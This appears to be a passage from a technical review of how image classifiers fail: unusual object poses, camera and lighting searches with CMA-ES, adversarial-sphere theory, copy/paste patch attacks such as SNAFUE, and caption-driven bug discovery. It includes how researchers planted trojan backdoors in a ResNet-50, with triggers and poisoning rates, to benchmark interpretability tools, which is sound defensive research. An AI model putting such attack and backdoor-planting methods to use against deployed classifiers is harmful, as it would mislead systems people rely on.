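The 3.09% figure measures a classifier's performance on one distribution of pictures, which is far from anything a car's camera would record. Alcorn and colleagues sampled depth uniformly from a range 28 units wide. In their matching set-up for the differentiable renderer, the object was between 2 and 30 units from the camera, whereas the ordinary views used distances of 4, 6 and 8. If the main experiment used the same range, 79% of the random poses were farther away than any ordinary view. An object that fills the width of the frame at 4 units takes up about 13% of it at 30. The classifier's correct answers clustered at short distances.

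Drawing yaw, pitch and roll independently also spreads orientations unevenly, because pitch alone determines how steeply the nose points up or down. In a third of the draws, a bus would stand on its nose or tail, within 30° of vertical. This would happen in 13% of draws if every orientation were equally likely, and it almost never happens on real roads.

Alcorn and colleagues also placed every object on a plain background in ImageNet's average colour. They wanted to know how the classifier recognises the object itself, and classifiers can often guess a label from the surroundings alone. The plain background makes the cause of a failure clearer, but it removes cues that a street would provide. They report that failing poses are also easy to find against real backgrounds, but give no rate.

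Small size can't explain all the errors. A side experiment applied the same random search to five balls, which look much the same from every side. The error rate was only 4% or 5% for three soccer balls, so the classifier recognized them at nearly every distance. It was 47% for a volleyball and 48% for a ping-pong ball, though the mistakes were often reasonable, such as "golf ball". A soccer ball still looks like a patterned circle from far away, however, so the soccer ball results may not apply to a distant bus standing on its nose, which anyone might find hard to name.

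An object's label may not be valid for every random pose. Alcorn and colleagues show many misclassified pictures that people can recognise, but they did not measure how many of the random poses people could name. They also call sorting an arbitrary pose into one of the classes "ill-posed".

In *Not all Views are Created Equal*, Michalkiewicz, Bai and colleagues (2024) offer a way to separate the cases. They looked for views at which a small turn of the camera greatly changes a model's internal description of the picture. Some of these views are accidental, meaning that the camera angle hides the object's shape, as when a painting is seen exactly edge-on. Others are merely uncommon. CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, correctly labelled 40.23% of stable views of household objects, 22.47% of uncommon ones and 0.84% of accidental ones. The drop for uncommon views is a weakness of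 the model, but much of the drop for accidental views is unavoidable because the picture no longer contains the needed information. The sorting was automatic and rough, and CLIP's groups agreed with a person's judgment in only 68.84% of cases. A random sample of poses contains both kinds of view, so a single accuracy figure combines the results for both.

Later tests of rotation gave much milder results. *Progress and Limitations of Deep Networks to Recognize Objects in Unusual Poses* (Abbas and Deny, 2023) compared 38 networks on upright and unusually oriented objects. Accuracy fell by 29.5% on average, and by 14.5% for the best network, Noisy Student, which had trained on a very large collection of photographs. Changing an object's size as well as its orientation made every network worse, which fits the suspicion that distance explains part of the 97%. These networks were also newer than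 Inception-v3, so the milder results have at least two causes.

### People and machines on the same poses

Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, supplied the missing human baseline. They rendered 51 objects without a background, both upright and rotated, and asked 24 people, five image classifiers and seven VLMs to choose between two labels for each picture, so guessing would be right half the time. In timed trials, people saw the picture for 40 or 150 milliseconds before a flickering pattern replaced it. In untimed trials, they could look for as long as they wanted, and took two seconds on average.

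| Viewer | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 ms | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 ms | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 98.0% | 96.6% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| SigLIP | 98.0% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4 (vision preview) | 100% | 79.7% |
| Five image classifiers, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
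| Claude 3 Opus | 92.2% | 45.8% |

People with enough time were just as accurate when the objects were rotated, so the labels still apply in these poses. Rotation made most of the models much less accurate. Claude 3 Opus could score below chance because an answer outside the two options counted as wrong.

Ollikka and colleagues chose 45 of the 96 rotated pictures because they had fooled EfficientNet, a version of the Noisy Student network, so the sample was not random. They left EfficientNet out of the comparison, but the wrong labels offered as choices were its most likely mistakes. Choosing between only two labels, the five classifiers scored 80.0% on the poses that EfficientNet got right and 54.2%, little better than guessing, on the others. People did equally well on both. EfficientNet fails on about 14.5% of random poses, and weighting the two groups by that rate would raise the classifiers'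 average from 67% to roughly 76%, still far below people's.

With brief exposures, people do about as badly as the classifiers, but they make different mistakes. The classifiers tended to fail on the same pictures as one another, while people failed on others. All five classifiers labelled a rotated stretcher as a matchstick, perhaps because of its thin legs, while most people got it right even at 40 milliseconds. People who saw a jellyfish only briefly often mistook it for a lampshade, which has a similar outline, whereas the classifiers could use the pattern on the jellyfish's surface. Al-Tahan, Shayanfar and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness to object rotation in humans and deep neural networks*, also found that people and networks made different errors. They used 176 objects and an exposure of 200 milliseconds, and people still did better than the networks. Both did worst on objects seen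 from above or below.

It is unclear what people do with the extra time. Ollikka and colleagues point to an older finding that people take longer to name a sketch the further it is turned from upright, and they suggest that feedback within the brain may be needed. A standard image classifier makes only one pass, so it can't use more time. *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception* (2025) repairs failures by giving models a comparable extra step, a search for a more typical view of the object before they classify it.

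The Gemini results show that a machine can match people on this test, but why it does so is uncertain. The 3D objects were available online, so Gemini's training data may have included pictures of them. The data may also have included more rotated objects in general, or having the two labels before answering may have helped, as people had in the untimed trials.

### Tests of newer models

More recent tests mostly measure related abilities. *Visual Language Models show widespread visual deficits on neuropsychological tests* (2025) gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 51 tests from clinics and psychology laboratories. All three did well at recognising objects from different 3D viewpoints. But each scored far enough below healthy adults on 16 to 18 tests to count as clinically impaired, and their weak points included simple tasks such as comparing the orientation of lines. The good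 result on viewpoints is hard to reconcile with Claude's 62.5% in the table. One difference is that the pictures in the neuropsychological tests were not chosen based on any network's failures.

Models are also poor at judging rotation itself. *RotBench* (2025) tested whether GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro could tell if a photograph was turned by 90°, 180° or 270°. On a set of 50 photographs, both models got all three rotations right for only five. *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026) tested whether models could estimate the angle between two views of an object, and three open models answered 0°, 90° or 180° at least 91.8% of the time, whatever the true angle. A model can fail these tests and still name an upside-down bus correctly, so the tests don't measure how often current models misname rotated objects. Since the best models of 2024 already matched people on isolated objects, such naming errors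 may now be rare in the strongest models.

Training on several views of the same scene seems to help models perceive 3D shape. In *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (2026), a model trained this way, VGGT, matched people on a test of shape perception across viewpoints, while CLIP and two other standard image models fell short at every size tested. This supports what Alcorn and colleagues suggested, that networks would benefit from 3D information, although the test does not involve naming objects.

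Viewing time still affects how the newest models compare with people. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 20 VLMs and 153 people on questions about pictures. Few of the questions concerned unusual poses. Thirteen models beat people who saw each picture for 80 milliseconds and read the question afterwards. Only six, including Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6 Luna, beat people who read the question first and could look at the picture for as long as they liked.

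## Failures inside the training distribution

Classifiers may fail on unusual poses because their training photographs include so few of them. Madan and colleagues tested whether such failures remain when the training pictures cover the whole range of views. They trained classifiers on pictures with known camera and lighting settings, then searched the same range of settings for errors and found many. The journal version has a new title, *In-Distribution Adversarial Attacks on Object Recognition Models Using Gradient-Free Search* (Madan, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025).

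### A training set with known limits

No formula gives the probability that a particular photograph would appear in ImageNet, so if a classifier fails on a photograph taken from slightly further left, a tester can't tell whether that photograph lies inside the training distribution. Pixel attacks have the same problem, because photographs with crafted noise may lie outside the distribution.

Madan and colleagues rendered their training images from 3D models and drew every camera and lighting setting from a range fixed in advance. Any new setting inside that range could equally have appeared in training, so an error on it is an in-distribution failure.

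Each picture shows one object from ShapeNet, a public collection of 3D models. Ten numbers describe the camera: three for its position, three for the point it faces, three for which way is up, and one for the field of view. Eleven numbers describe each light: three for its position, three for the point it faces, two for its size, and three for its colour. A scene has one to four lights, so it takes between 21 and 54 numbers to describe.

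The camera can be anywhere from 0.5 to 8 units from the centre, in any direction, with a field of view between 35° and 100°. The "up" direction is also random, so upside-down views are as common as upright ones. "In-distribution" here means inside these ranges, which include many views that would be unusual in ordinary photographs. Madan and colleagues rendered 1,000 pictures of each object, about half a million in total. They gave every object the same surface material so that a classifier couldn't use colour or texture to predict the label.

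### How CMA-ES moves the camera

The search, which Madan and colleagues call CMA-Search, starts from a picture that the classifier labels correctly. For a picture of a car, it works like this:

1. Centre a ten-dimensional Gaussian on the camera settings of the starting picture.
2. Draw several new settings from the Gaussian, render the car with each one, and run the classifier on the results.
3. If the classifier mislabels any of these pictures, stop and return its settings.
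4. Otherwise, rank the settings by the probability that the classifier gives to "car", with the lowest probability first.
5. Move the centre of the Gaussian towards the top-ranked settings, and stretch it in the directions where they lie.
6. Repeat from line 2, for up to 15 rounds.

*The CMA Evolution Strategy* (Hansen, 2016) describes the update. By default, a search over ten numbers draws ten candidates per round and moves the centre of the Gaussian to a weighted average of the best five. The best candidate has a weight of 46% and the fifth has 3%. If the best candidates tend to put the camera both lower and closer, the Gaussian stretches in that direction, and the next round tries more settings of that kind. The Gaussian's overall width grows when successive moves point the same way and shrinks when they cancel out.

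CMA-ES uses only the ranking of the candidates, so the size of the differences between their scores doesn't matter. This helps when a classifier's confidence is close to 100% everywhere, because the gradient can then be too small to follow. The search also needs few renderings, at most 150 for 15 rounds of ten candidates. Estimating one gradient over ten numbers by finite differences would take 20 renderings, so 150 renderings would allow only seven steps.

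A Gaussian is unbounded, so some candidates can fall outside the training range. Hansen describes two simple remedies: redrawing the candidate, or scoring the nearest permitted point and adding a penalty that grows with the candidate's distance from it. Madan and colleagues state that their search stays within the distribution, but their published pseudocode doesn't enforce this. This matters most for starting images near the edge of the range.

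The same optimiser, CMA-ES, can also produce crafted noise. *Black-box adversarial attacks using Evolution Strategies* (2021) applied it to pixels and compared it with two other evolution strategies. On ResNet-50, only CMA-ES found good attacks with very small perturbations.

### How often the search succeeds

For ResNet18, a small standard network, the camera search found a failure for 71% of the correctly labelled starting pictures, with an average change of 1.83% in the camera's position. The lighting search succeeded for 42%, with an average change of 6.52%. For ViT, a vision transformer that processes a picture as a sequence of patches, the camera search succeeded for about 85% of pictures.

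The 1.83% figure covers only the change in the camera's position, although the search could vary all ten numbers. An earlier version of the paper reports changes of up to 11.6% in the point the camera faces, so the view as a whole can change by more than 1.83%. The search also stops at the first failure it finds, which may not be the closest one.

Each rate comes from 200 searches (ten repeats with 20 starting pictures each), so sampling error alone gives the 71% a margin of about six percentage points either way. A longer search would probably find more failures, since 15 rounds is short for CMA-ES.

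Madan and colleagues also tested two networks designed to be insensitive to sideways shifts of the picture. Shifting caused no error for almost 95% of pictures, but the camera search still found errors for 53% of pictures on one of these networks. Unlike a sideways shift, moving the camera changes which parts of an object are visible and how large they appear.

Applying the method to photographs requires an approximation, so Madan and colleagues used a view-synthesis model, which estimates from one photograph how the scene would look from a slightly different position. CMA-Search then varied the camera's movement along three axes and found errors on views close to the original ImageNet photographs, for both ResNet18 and CLIP. Madan and colleagues left out the blurry pictures that the view-synthesis model sometimes produced, but they acknowledge that they can't be sure the remaining pictures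 are in-distribution. These results are examples of failures and don't measure how often failures occur. The journal version reports similar failures on Co3D, a collection of real objects filmed from many angles.

### Failures in two boxes of points

To look for the cause, Madan and colleagues used a much simpler task. They drew points uniformly from two boxes that don't overlap, in 20, 100 or 500 dimensions, and trained networks to tell which box a point came from. A decision tree, which compares one number at a time with a threshold, can solve this task easily.

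The networks were more than 99% accurate on new points in nearly every condition. But until the training set became very large, CMA-Search found an in-distribution failure near almost every correctly classified point. The search could run for up to 1,500 rounds here, a hundred times as many as for images.

More training data eventually helped, but the amount needed grew steeply with dimension. Going from 20 to 100 dimensions raised the requirement almost 100-fold, close to the cube of the fivefold increase in dimension. At 500 dimensions, even 10 million training points weren't enough. At 100 dimensions, adding 20,000 discovered failures to 100,000 ordinary training points made no difference.

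Robustness also varied between networks trained in the same way. Madan and colleagues took one robust network, trained on 100,000 points in 20 dimensions, and changed one source of randomness at a time.

| What changed | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Only the random draws of CMA-Search | 14% |
| The random order of training | 22% |
| The sample of training points | 8% |
| The network's initial weights | 99% |

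The robust network was robust because it happened to start from favorable initial weights. Networks trained on the same points from other initial weights failed near almost every point.

### Gradients, spheres and the 60-dimension limit

Madan and colleagues say that earlier work with projected gradient descent, *Adversarial Spheres* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018), could find in-distribution failures only above about 60 dimensions. They give this as a reason to use CMA-ES. *Adversarial Spheres* is a separate study from Gilmer's critique of pixel budgets.

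The task was to tell apart points on two spheres with the same centre, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.3. In 500 dimensions, a network trained on 50 million points made no errors on 20 million random test points. The researchers then ran a gradient search that rescaled the point after every step to keep it on its sphere, so every point it reached still belonged to the original class and was as likely as any other point on that sphere. The search found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from the starting points. Two random points on the inner sphere are about 1.41 apart, so although these errors were extremely rare, they were close to typical points.

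This shows that gradient search can find in-distribution failures if a projection keeps it inside the distribution. Below about 60 dimensions, however, Gilmer and colleagues could train networks for which the search found no errors. They caution that a failed search doesn't prove there are none, but these networks may have had no errors, or almost no errors. In two dimensions, a dense grid of test points revealed no errors on either circle, even though the network had trained on only 100 points.

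The limit may therefore come from the networks rather than the gradients. Madan and colleagues used boxes instead of spheres, and far less training data in some conditions, so their success in 20 dimensions doesn't show that a gradient search would have failed on the same networks. By the $\sqrt d$ rule for linear models, the gradient's advantage over random directions is still about 4.5-fold in 20 dimensions, down from about 22-fold in 500.

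Madan and colleagues also report that gradient descent through a differentiable renderer performed poorly in their 3D scenes, which they attribute to the small number of dimensions. Noisy gradients are another possible cause, as in the pose experiments of Alcorn and colleagues. Running both optimisers on the same networks, with the same number of renderings, would help settle the question.

### Why rare errors can be close to everything

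The spheres also show how a network can be almost always right and still have an error close to almost every point. For any model with accuracy $p$ on the inner sphere in $d$ dimensions, Gilmer and colleagues proved that the average distance $D$ to the nearest error is limited to roughly

$$D \lesssim \frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt d},$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the number of standard deviations above the mean at which a bell curve has a share $p$ of its area to the left. For 99% accuracy it is 2.33. In 500 dimensions, $\sqrt d$ is 22.4, so the average distance is at most about 0.10.

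This is because a single coordinate of a random point on a high-dimensional sphere is usually tiny, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt d$. Almost all of the surface therefore lies close to the equator, whichever point is chosen as the pole. Errors are as far as possible from other points when they are all in a cap around one pole. But a cap that covers 1% of the surface extends down to a height of only 0.10 above the equator, and most other points are just below it.

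Increasing the average distance to the nearest error requires a far lower error rate. Roughly doubling it, from 0.10 to 0.21, means cutting the error rate from one in 100 to about one in 600,000.

The theorem describes what follows if a model makes errors, but it doesn't prove that a model has to make them. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) gives a method that classifies the two spheres almost perfectly with a modest amount of data, even under attack. The method links any two points that are within a distance of just over 1.41 of each other. Nearly all pairs on the inner sphere are that close, whereas pairs on the outer sphere are typically 1.84 apart, so the inner points form one large cluster and the outer points stay isolated.

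### Misplaced boundaries or stray spikes

Madan and colleagues consider two explanations for in-distribution failures. According to the ground-truth boundary theory, most points in a high-dimensional dataset lie close to the true boundary between classes, but training data is sparse near any one stretch of it. The network therefore learns a slightly misplaced boundary, and it misclassifies points that fall between the two boundaries, close to many correctly classified points. The second explanation is under-regularisation, in which training doesn't keep the learned function smooth enough, so narrow spikes of wrong answers are scattered throughout the data.

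Suppose a network takes a single number as input and should answer "A" below 50 and "B" above it. If its boundary is misplaced, it might switch at 52, and all its errors would lie between 50 and 52. If it has spikes instead, it might switch at exactly 50 but also answer "B" at 13 and "A" at 71.

To tell a misplaced boundary from spikes for the two boxes, Madan and colleagues took a flat slice through the data. One axis ran from a correctly classified point to the failure CMA-Search found near it, and the other ran in a random direction at right angles to the first. They tested the network on a grid of points across the slice. The correct answers formed one continuous region, with a band of errors between it and the edge of the class. Every slice they made had this pattern, which fits a misplaced boundary much better than spikes.

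But other results suggest that the position of the data isn't the whole explanation. Two networks trained on the same points can have attack success rates as far apart as 14% and 99% because of their initial weights, even though the true boundary is the same for both. On the spheres, Gilmer and colleagues started one simple network from weights that made no errors anywhere. Within 1,000 steps of training, the search could find errors. Training lowered the average loss, but the worst-case loss rose sharply.

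Real pictures may also be less evenly spread than boxes and spheres. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1% of handwritten digits and is an average distance of 6.59 from the others. For an actual network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance was 1.3. The geometry of the digits would allow errors about five times as far away, so most of their closeness comes from the network. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) makes a related point with data on a 100-dimensional sphere, where a quite robust classifier exists if each class is concentrated in a small region.

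### Do the rendered pictures fit?

Madan and colleagues consider their results on rendered objects compelling evidence for the ground-truth boundary theory. But they have slices only for the boxes, because no one knows the true boundary between, say, pictures of cars and pictures of chairs.

The camera search raises a further difficulty for the theory because the object never changes, so every camera setting has the same correct label. The space of ten camera parameters therefore contains no true class boundary for an image to be near. The theory has to be about the much larger space of pixels, where a small camera movement can change many values at once. Within the camera settings, Madan and colleagues found errors spread across the whole range, with no clear pattern separating them from correct answers. These errors look at least as much like scattered spikes as like one misplaced boundary.

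The classifiers were also much less accurate than the networks in the simpler experiments. The table compares their accuracy on random new pictures with the lighting search's success rate. The search results come from the earlier version of the paper, which gives 33% for ResNet18 rather than the later version's 42%.

| Network | Accuracy, objects seen in training | Accuracy, new objects | Lighting search succeeds |
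|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 75% | 70% | 33% |
| ResNet18, pretrained | 76% | 70% | 23% |
| Anti-aliased network | 82% | 74% | 20% |
| Truly shift-invariant network | 80% | 72% | 24% |
| ViT | 58% | 59% | 54% |
| DeiT, another transformer | 63% | 64% | 41% |
| DeiT, distilled | 64% | 65% | 52% |

ResNet18 gets a quarter of random settings wrong. If errors were independent, ten random settings from the full range would include at least one error 94% of the time. Failures within the training distribution are therefore unsurprising. Their closeness to correct answers is more interesting, but it too is less surprising for a model with many errors. The lighting search succeeded least often on the most accurate network and most often on the least accurate one, as we would expect if it were largely finding errors that are common anyway.

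A fair baseline would try 150 random settings about as far from each starting picture as the failures CMA-Search finds. If these produced nearly as many errors, the 71% would mostly reflect the classifier's ordinary failure rate near pictures it gets right. The experiments with boxes and spheres don't have this problem, since those networks were nearly perfect on random points. A comparable test with pictures would need a classifier that gets well over 99% of random camera settings right.

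## Pasting natural patches into photographs

The searches over poses and camera settings showed a classifier one object at a time, so they couldn't find errors caused by a second object in the scene. A copy/paste attack pastes one natural picture into another to cause an unrelated misclassification. Casper, Nadeau and colleagues pasted a traffic light into a photograph of a bee (*Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, 2021), and ResNet-50 went from 55% confidence in "bee" to 97% confidence in "fly".

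To find this combination, they used gradients to adjust the internal activations of an image generator until it produced patches that made the classifier label bees as flies, whichever photograph of a bee they used. The patches showed coloured circles, which suggested a traffic light. A synthetic patch may work because of its circles or because of a subtler pattern that people overlook. Pasting in a photograph of a real traffic light also tested the first explanation, because the photograph has the circles without any crafted pattern.

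This procedure relied on a person to notice the circles and think of a traffic light. In *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022) automated the procedure with SNAFUE (Search for Natural Adversarial Features Using Embeddings).

### How SNAFUE picks a patch

In one example, SNAFUE looked for natural pictures that make a classifier label photocopiers as printers. The classifier was ResNet-18, trained on ImageNet.

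1. Use gradients to adjust the generator until its patch turns "photocopier" into "printer" wherever it is pasted. Penalise patches that look like printers. Make 30 patches and keep the ten strongest.
2. Run these ten and about a quarter of a million natural patches through the classifier, and record the activations of its last layer before the class scores.
3. Find the 300 natural patches whose activations are most similar to those of any synthetic patch. Leave out any patch for which the classifier ranks "printer" among its ten likeliest labels.
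4. Paste each of the 300 at random positions into 50 photographs of photocopiers, and keep the ten that raise the probability of "printer" most.

The search found that cats can cause this error.

The similarity between a natural patch with activations $u$ and a synthetic patch with activations $v$ is the cosine of the angle between them, $u\cdot v/(\|u\|\|v\|)$. Before the comparison, SNAFUE multiplies the $j$th activation of every synthetic patch by

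$$w_j = \max\!\left(0,\; 1-\frac{\sigma_j}{\mu_j}\right),$$

where $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ are the mean and standard deviation of that activation across the ten synthetic patches. An activation with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 gets a weight of 0.75. If the standard deviation exceeds the mean, the weight is zero. The match therefore depends mostly on what the successful patches have in common. SNAFUE also scales each synthetic patch's activations according to its success, but a cosine ignores length, so in the published formula this only removes the weakest patch.

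SNAFUE compares patches by the tested model's own activations, so two patches count as similar if the network processes them similarly, whether or not they look alike to a person. This also saves computation. Trying every natural patch in 50 photographs would take more than 12 million queries for each pair of classes. SNAFUE runs each natural patch through the network once, reuses the result for every pair, and then needs only 15,000 queries to test the 300 candidates. Most of the remaining computation goes into making the synthetic patches.

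SNAFUE thus uses gradients and white-box access to find pictures that contain no crafted noise. DASH, the search by Augustin and colleagues, also moves from synthetic to natural images. But SNAFUE's final pictures are only partly natural, because an ordinary photograph of a cat on a photocopier wouldn't show the cat as a square picture covering 15% of the scene. A patch at a random position may also hide the part that identifies the photocopier.

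### Known attacks, new attacks and control patches

Casper and colleagues knew of nine successful copy/paste attacks on ImageNet classifiers, all of which had needed a person to interpret the network and try out pictures. SNAFUE found working patches for all nine without human help. In most cases the patches showed features similar to the original ones, and SNAFUE also found some features that the earlier studies had not reported.

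For a broader search, they took each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and targeted the five labels that the network most readily confused with it. This gave 5,000 pairs of classes and 50,000 natural patches. They defined a patch's success rate as the share of photographs that the network gave the target label with the patch, minus the share it gave that label without the patch. For 963 pairs, the best patch had a success rate of at least 50%. For all but one pair, at least one patch fooled the network on at least one photograph.

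Of all 50,000 patches, 6.9% succeeded at least half the time. For comparison, Casper and colleagues cut patches from the centre of photographs of the target class and screened them in the same proportion. Of these control patches, 10.4% reached the same level. The control patches had an advantage because they showed part of the target. In the photocopier example, a control patch would show part of a printer, which makes "printer" a reasonable answer. SNAFUE excluded patches that the network associated with the target and still reached two-thirds of the control rate.

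The control doesn't show how much of the success comes from matching activations. Screening 300 candidates and keeping the best ten would improve the results even for randomly chosen patches, and success did rise with the number of candidates screened. A control that screened 300 random patches from the same library would separate the effect of matching from that of screening. The reported rates may also be slightly too high, because SNAFUE apparently chose and scored its patches on the same 50 photographs of each class.

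The attacks worked much less well between unrelated classes. Casper and colleagues, who had failures to detect pedestrians in mind, tried to make the network label ten kinds of clothing as ten kinds of traffic-related object, such as a fire engine or a street sign. The synthetic patches usually succeeded on more than half of the photographs, but only one of the 1,000 natural patches did. Either the search missed better natural patches, or much of the synthetic patches' effect came from patterns that natural pictures rarely contain.

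Some of the errors that SNAFUE found probably come from biases in the training data. For example, patches showing cats made the network label envelopes as cartons, and patches showing young children made it label tandem bicycles as tricycles. Other errors seem to come from features that the network fails to tell apart, such as those of black-and-white birds and killer whales. SNAFUE sometimes returned ten patches with no clear common feature, or with several. It also returned an unsurprising association, using African elephants as patches to make the network label a hippopotamus as an Indian elephant.

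### Planting faults to test the tools

It is hard to tell whether an interpretation such as "cats turn envelopes into cartons" is correct, because no one has a list of a network's faults. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, therefore planted 12 faults in a ResNet-50 and measured how well people could identify them with the help of nine tools. The faults were trojans, which are associations between a trigger and a wrong label that someone has deliberately trained into a network. There were four of each kind:

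- A patch trojan responds to a small picture pasted into the photograph. A smiley emoji, for instance, produces the label "bullfrog".
- A style trojan responds to the look of the whole picture. A piggy bank redrawn in the style of jellybeans becomes a "ruler".
- A natural-feature trojan responds to an object that was already in the photograph. A fork produces "cicada".

For each patch or style trojan, the researchers altered and relabelled about one in 3,000 training pictures. For each natural-feature trojan, they relabelled about one in 1,500 without altering them. The patches then produced the intended wrong label in 92% to 98% of tests, the styles in 82% to 100%, and the natural features in 31% to 43%. Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by 2.9 percentage points.

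Each tool produced ten pictures for each trojan, and 100 people per tool tried to pick the trigger from eight options. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. Another 100 people saw the output of all nine tools. Four of the tools were forms of feature visualisation, which synthesises a picture that strongly activates a chosen neuron. TABOR was made to reconstruct trojan triggers.

| Tool | Patches | Styles | Natural features | All 12 |
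|---|---|---|---|---|
| All nine tools together | 58% | 8% | 81% | 49% |
| Generator patches, optimised singly | 51% | 12% | 80% | 47% |
| Patches from a retrained generator | 42% | 13% | 71% | 42% |
| SNAFUE | 29% | 10% | 77% | 39% |
| Visualised output neuron, drawn by a small network | 62% | 6% | 45% | 37% |
| Patches optimised pixel by pixel | 48% | 18% | 25% | 30% |
| Visualised inner neurons, drawn by a small network | 29% | 10% | 33% | 24% |
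| TABOR | 20% | 27% | 9% | 18% |
| Visualised output neuron, built from waves | 12% | 13% | 11% | 12% |
| Visualised inner neurons, built from waves | 11% | 18% | 7% | 12% |

SNAFUE averaged 39%, doing well on natural features, the kind of fault it was designed to find, and poorly on the rest. Results also varied widely within each kind of fault. With singly optimised generator patches, 98% of people identified the fork, but with patches from the retrained generator only 1% did, far fewer than would have by guessing. With either tool, at least 99% identified the sandwich trigger. Showing people the results from all the tools was only slightly better than using the best single tool, and the difference was not statistically significant.

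Casper and colleagues also tested 16 saliency methods, which highlight the parts of a picture that most affect a network's answer. Even on pictures that already contained a patch trigger, only one method consistently located the trigger better than a simple edge detector, which ignores the network.

### Planted faults and faults nobody planted

Success on this benchmark is weak evidence that a tool will find ordinary faults. Planting a trojan tends to create a strong association between trigger and label, so Casper and colleagues warn that trojans may be much easier to find than real bugs. But the strength of the association can't be the only factor. The style trojans were among the most reliable of the 12, yet people identified them at about the rate expected from guessing. The natural-feature trojans worked less than half the time and were the easiest to identify. The form of a fault may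 matter more than its strength, and the designers of a planted fault could name its form in advance.

A follow-up competition included a more realistic challenge, in which entrants had to name triggers without multiple-choice options. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports five entries' guesses at four secret natural-feature triggers: a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. The SNAFUE entry identified only the spoon, and two others identified three triggers each. An improved version of the retrained generator identified all four, as did *TextCAVs* (2024), which measures how sensitive a network is to concepts written in words.

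Both methods can compare the trojaned network with a clean one. TextCAVs, for example, can rank concepts by how much more the trojaned network responds to them. This comparison is very useful for finding planted faults, but it can't be used to find natural ones because no one has a copy of the network without them.

SNAFUE's wrong guesses may also be better than their score suggests. Its guess was boxing gloves for the trigger that produced "punching bag", and a barrel for the one that produced "drum". The network could easily have learned both associations from ordinary photographs, but a benchmark that counts only planted faults would mark such a discovery as an error. Casper and colleagues call trojan tests "a basic sanity check", which seems right for tools meant to find visible triggers.

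Some direct evidence comes from tools that group similar pictures a model gets wrong. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) tested such tools on models with known weak spots. Its own tool, PlaneSpot, matched or beat the others in many cases. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) then tried PlaneSpot and another tool, Domino, on an object detector with no planted faults. Fifteen people looked at groups of errors and described where they thought the detector did badly. The researchers checked each description by measuring the detector's accuracy on a new sample of matching photographs.

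People formed correct descriptions more often with either tool than with a random selection of errors. This suggests that tools that succeed on known faults also help people to some extent. However, Johnson and colleagues chose both tools because they had done well on earlier benchmarks. The study included no tool that had done badly, so it can't show whether benchmark scores predict usefulness.

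The study also found no significant relationship between how many pictures in a group fitted a person's description and whether that description was correct. Different people often described the same group differently. This is a concern for SNAFUE, which tests individual patches but leaves the description to a person. Ten successful patches that all show cats don't establish that cats in general cause the error.

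An automated system can check its own descriptions. In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) built a system that proposes a feature a model may rely on, generates new pictures with and without it, and revises the proposal if the model's scores don't differ as expected. They developed a benchmark of 130 models with planted dependencies, then applied the system to ordinary models. It reported that CLIP recognises teachers partly by their classrooms, and that the object detector YOLOv8 relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. The planted dependencies were simpler than these, because a separate detector lowered the model's score whenever the chosen feature was missing. But the check doesn't require planted dependencies. An equivalent check for SNAFUE would be to paste cats that the search had not selected into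 new photographs of envelopes, and count how many the network labels as cartons.

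## Searching over descriptions and edits written in words

SNAFUE returns pictures, and a person must work out what they have in common. A search can instead vary written descriptions and use an image generator to turn them into pictures, so that every failure comes with text anyone can read and test. Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022), in *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, built an early search of this kind from two existing models, Imagen for generating pictures from text and Flamingo for captioning them. In one example, they looked for descriptions of flies that produce pictures a ResNet-50 misclassifies as bees.

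1. Ask Imagen for "a realistic photograph of a fly (insect)" many times, and record how often the classifier is wrong.
2. Sort the misclassified pictures by their wrong label, then group those that a neural network represents similarly.
3. Have Flamingo describe each group in a few short sentences, covering things like the background and where the fly is sitting.
4. Generate new pictures from that caption and measure the failure rate again.
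5. Try the caption's sentences one at a time, then drop adjectives, to find a short description that still causes failures.

A description $z$ counts as a discovery if it makes errors on the class $y$ more likely than they already were:

$$P\big(f(x)\neq y \mid y, z\big) \;>\; P\big(f(x)\neq y \mid y\big).$$

Adding "it is on a flower" raised the rate of "bee" answers for flies from 0.0014% to 0.72%, about 500-fold. To collect 20 such errors, Wiles and colleagues had to generate 1.4 million images of plain flies but only 2,800 of flies on flowers. The overall failure rate rose from 0.48% to 4.11%. These rates are low partly because an answer counted as wrong only if none of the classifier's three most likely labels was close to the right one. ViT-B/8, a much more accurate network, had the same weakness but labeled only 0.0027% of flies on flowers as bees.

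The search can miss descriptions that cause more errors than the ones it finds. For Persian cats mistaken for snow leopards, it found that a green background raised the error rate to 0.0032%. When Wiles and colleagues tried cats walking in snow, the rate was 0.016%. Imagen rarely generates a cat in snow unless the prompt mentions snow, so the first step had produced no such errors for Flamingo to describe.

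### Generated failures and real photographs

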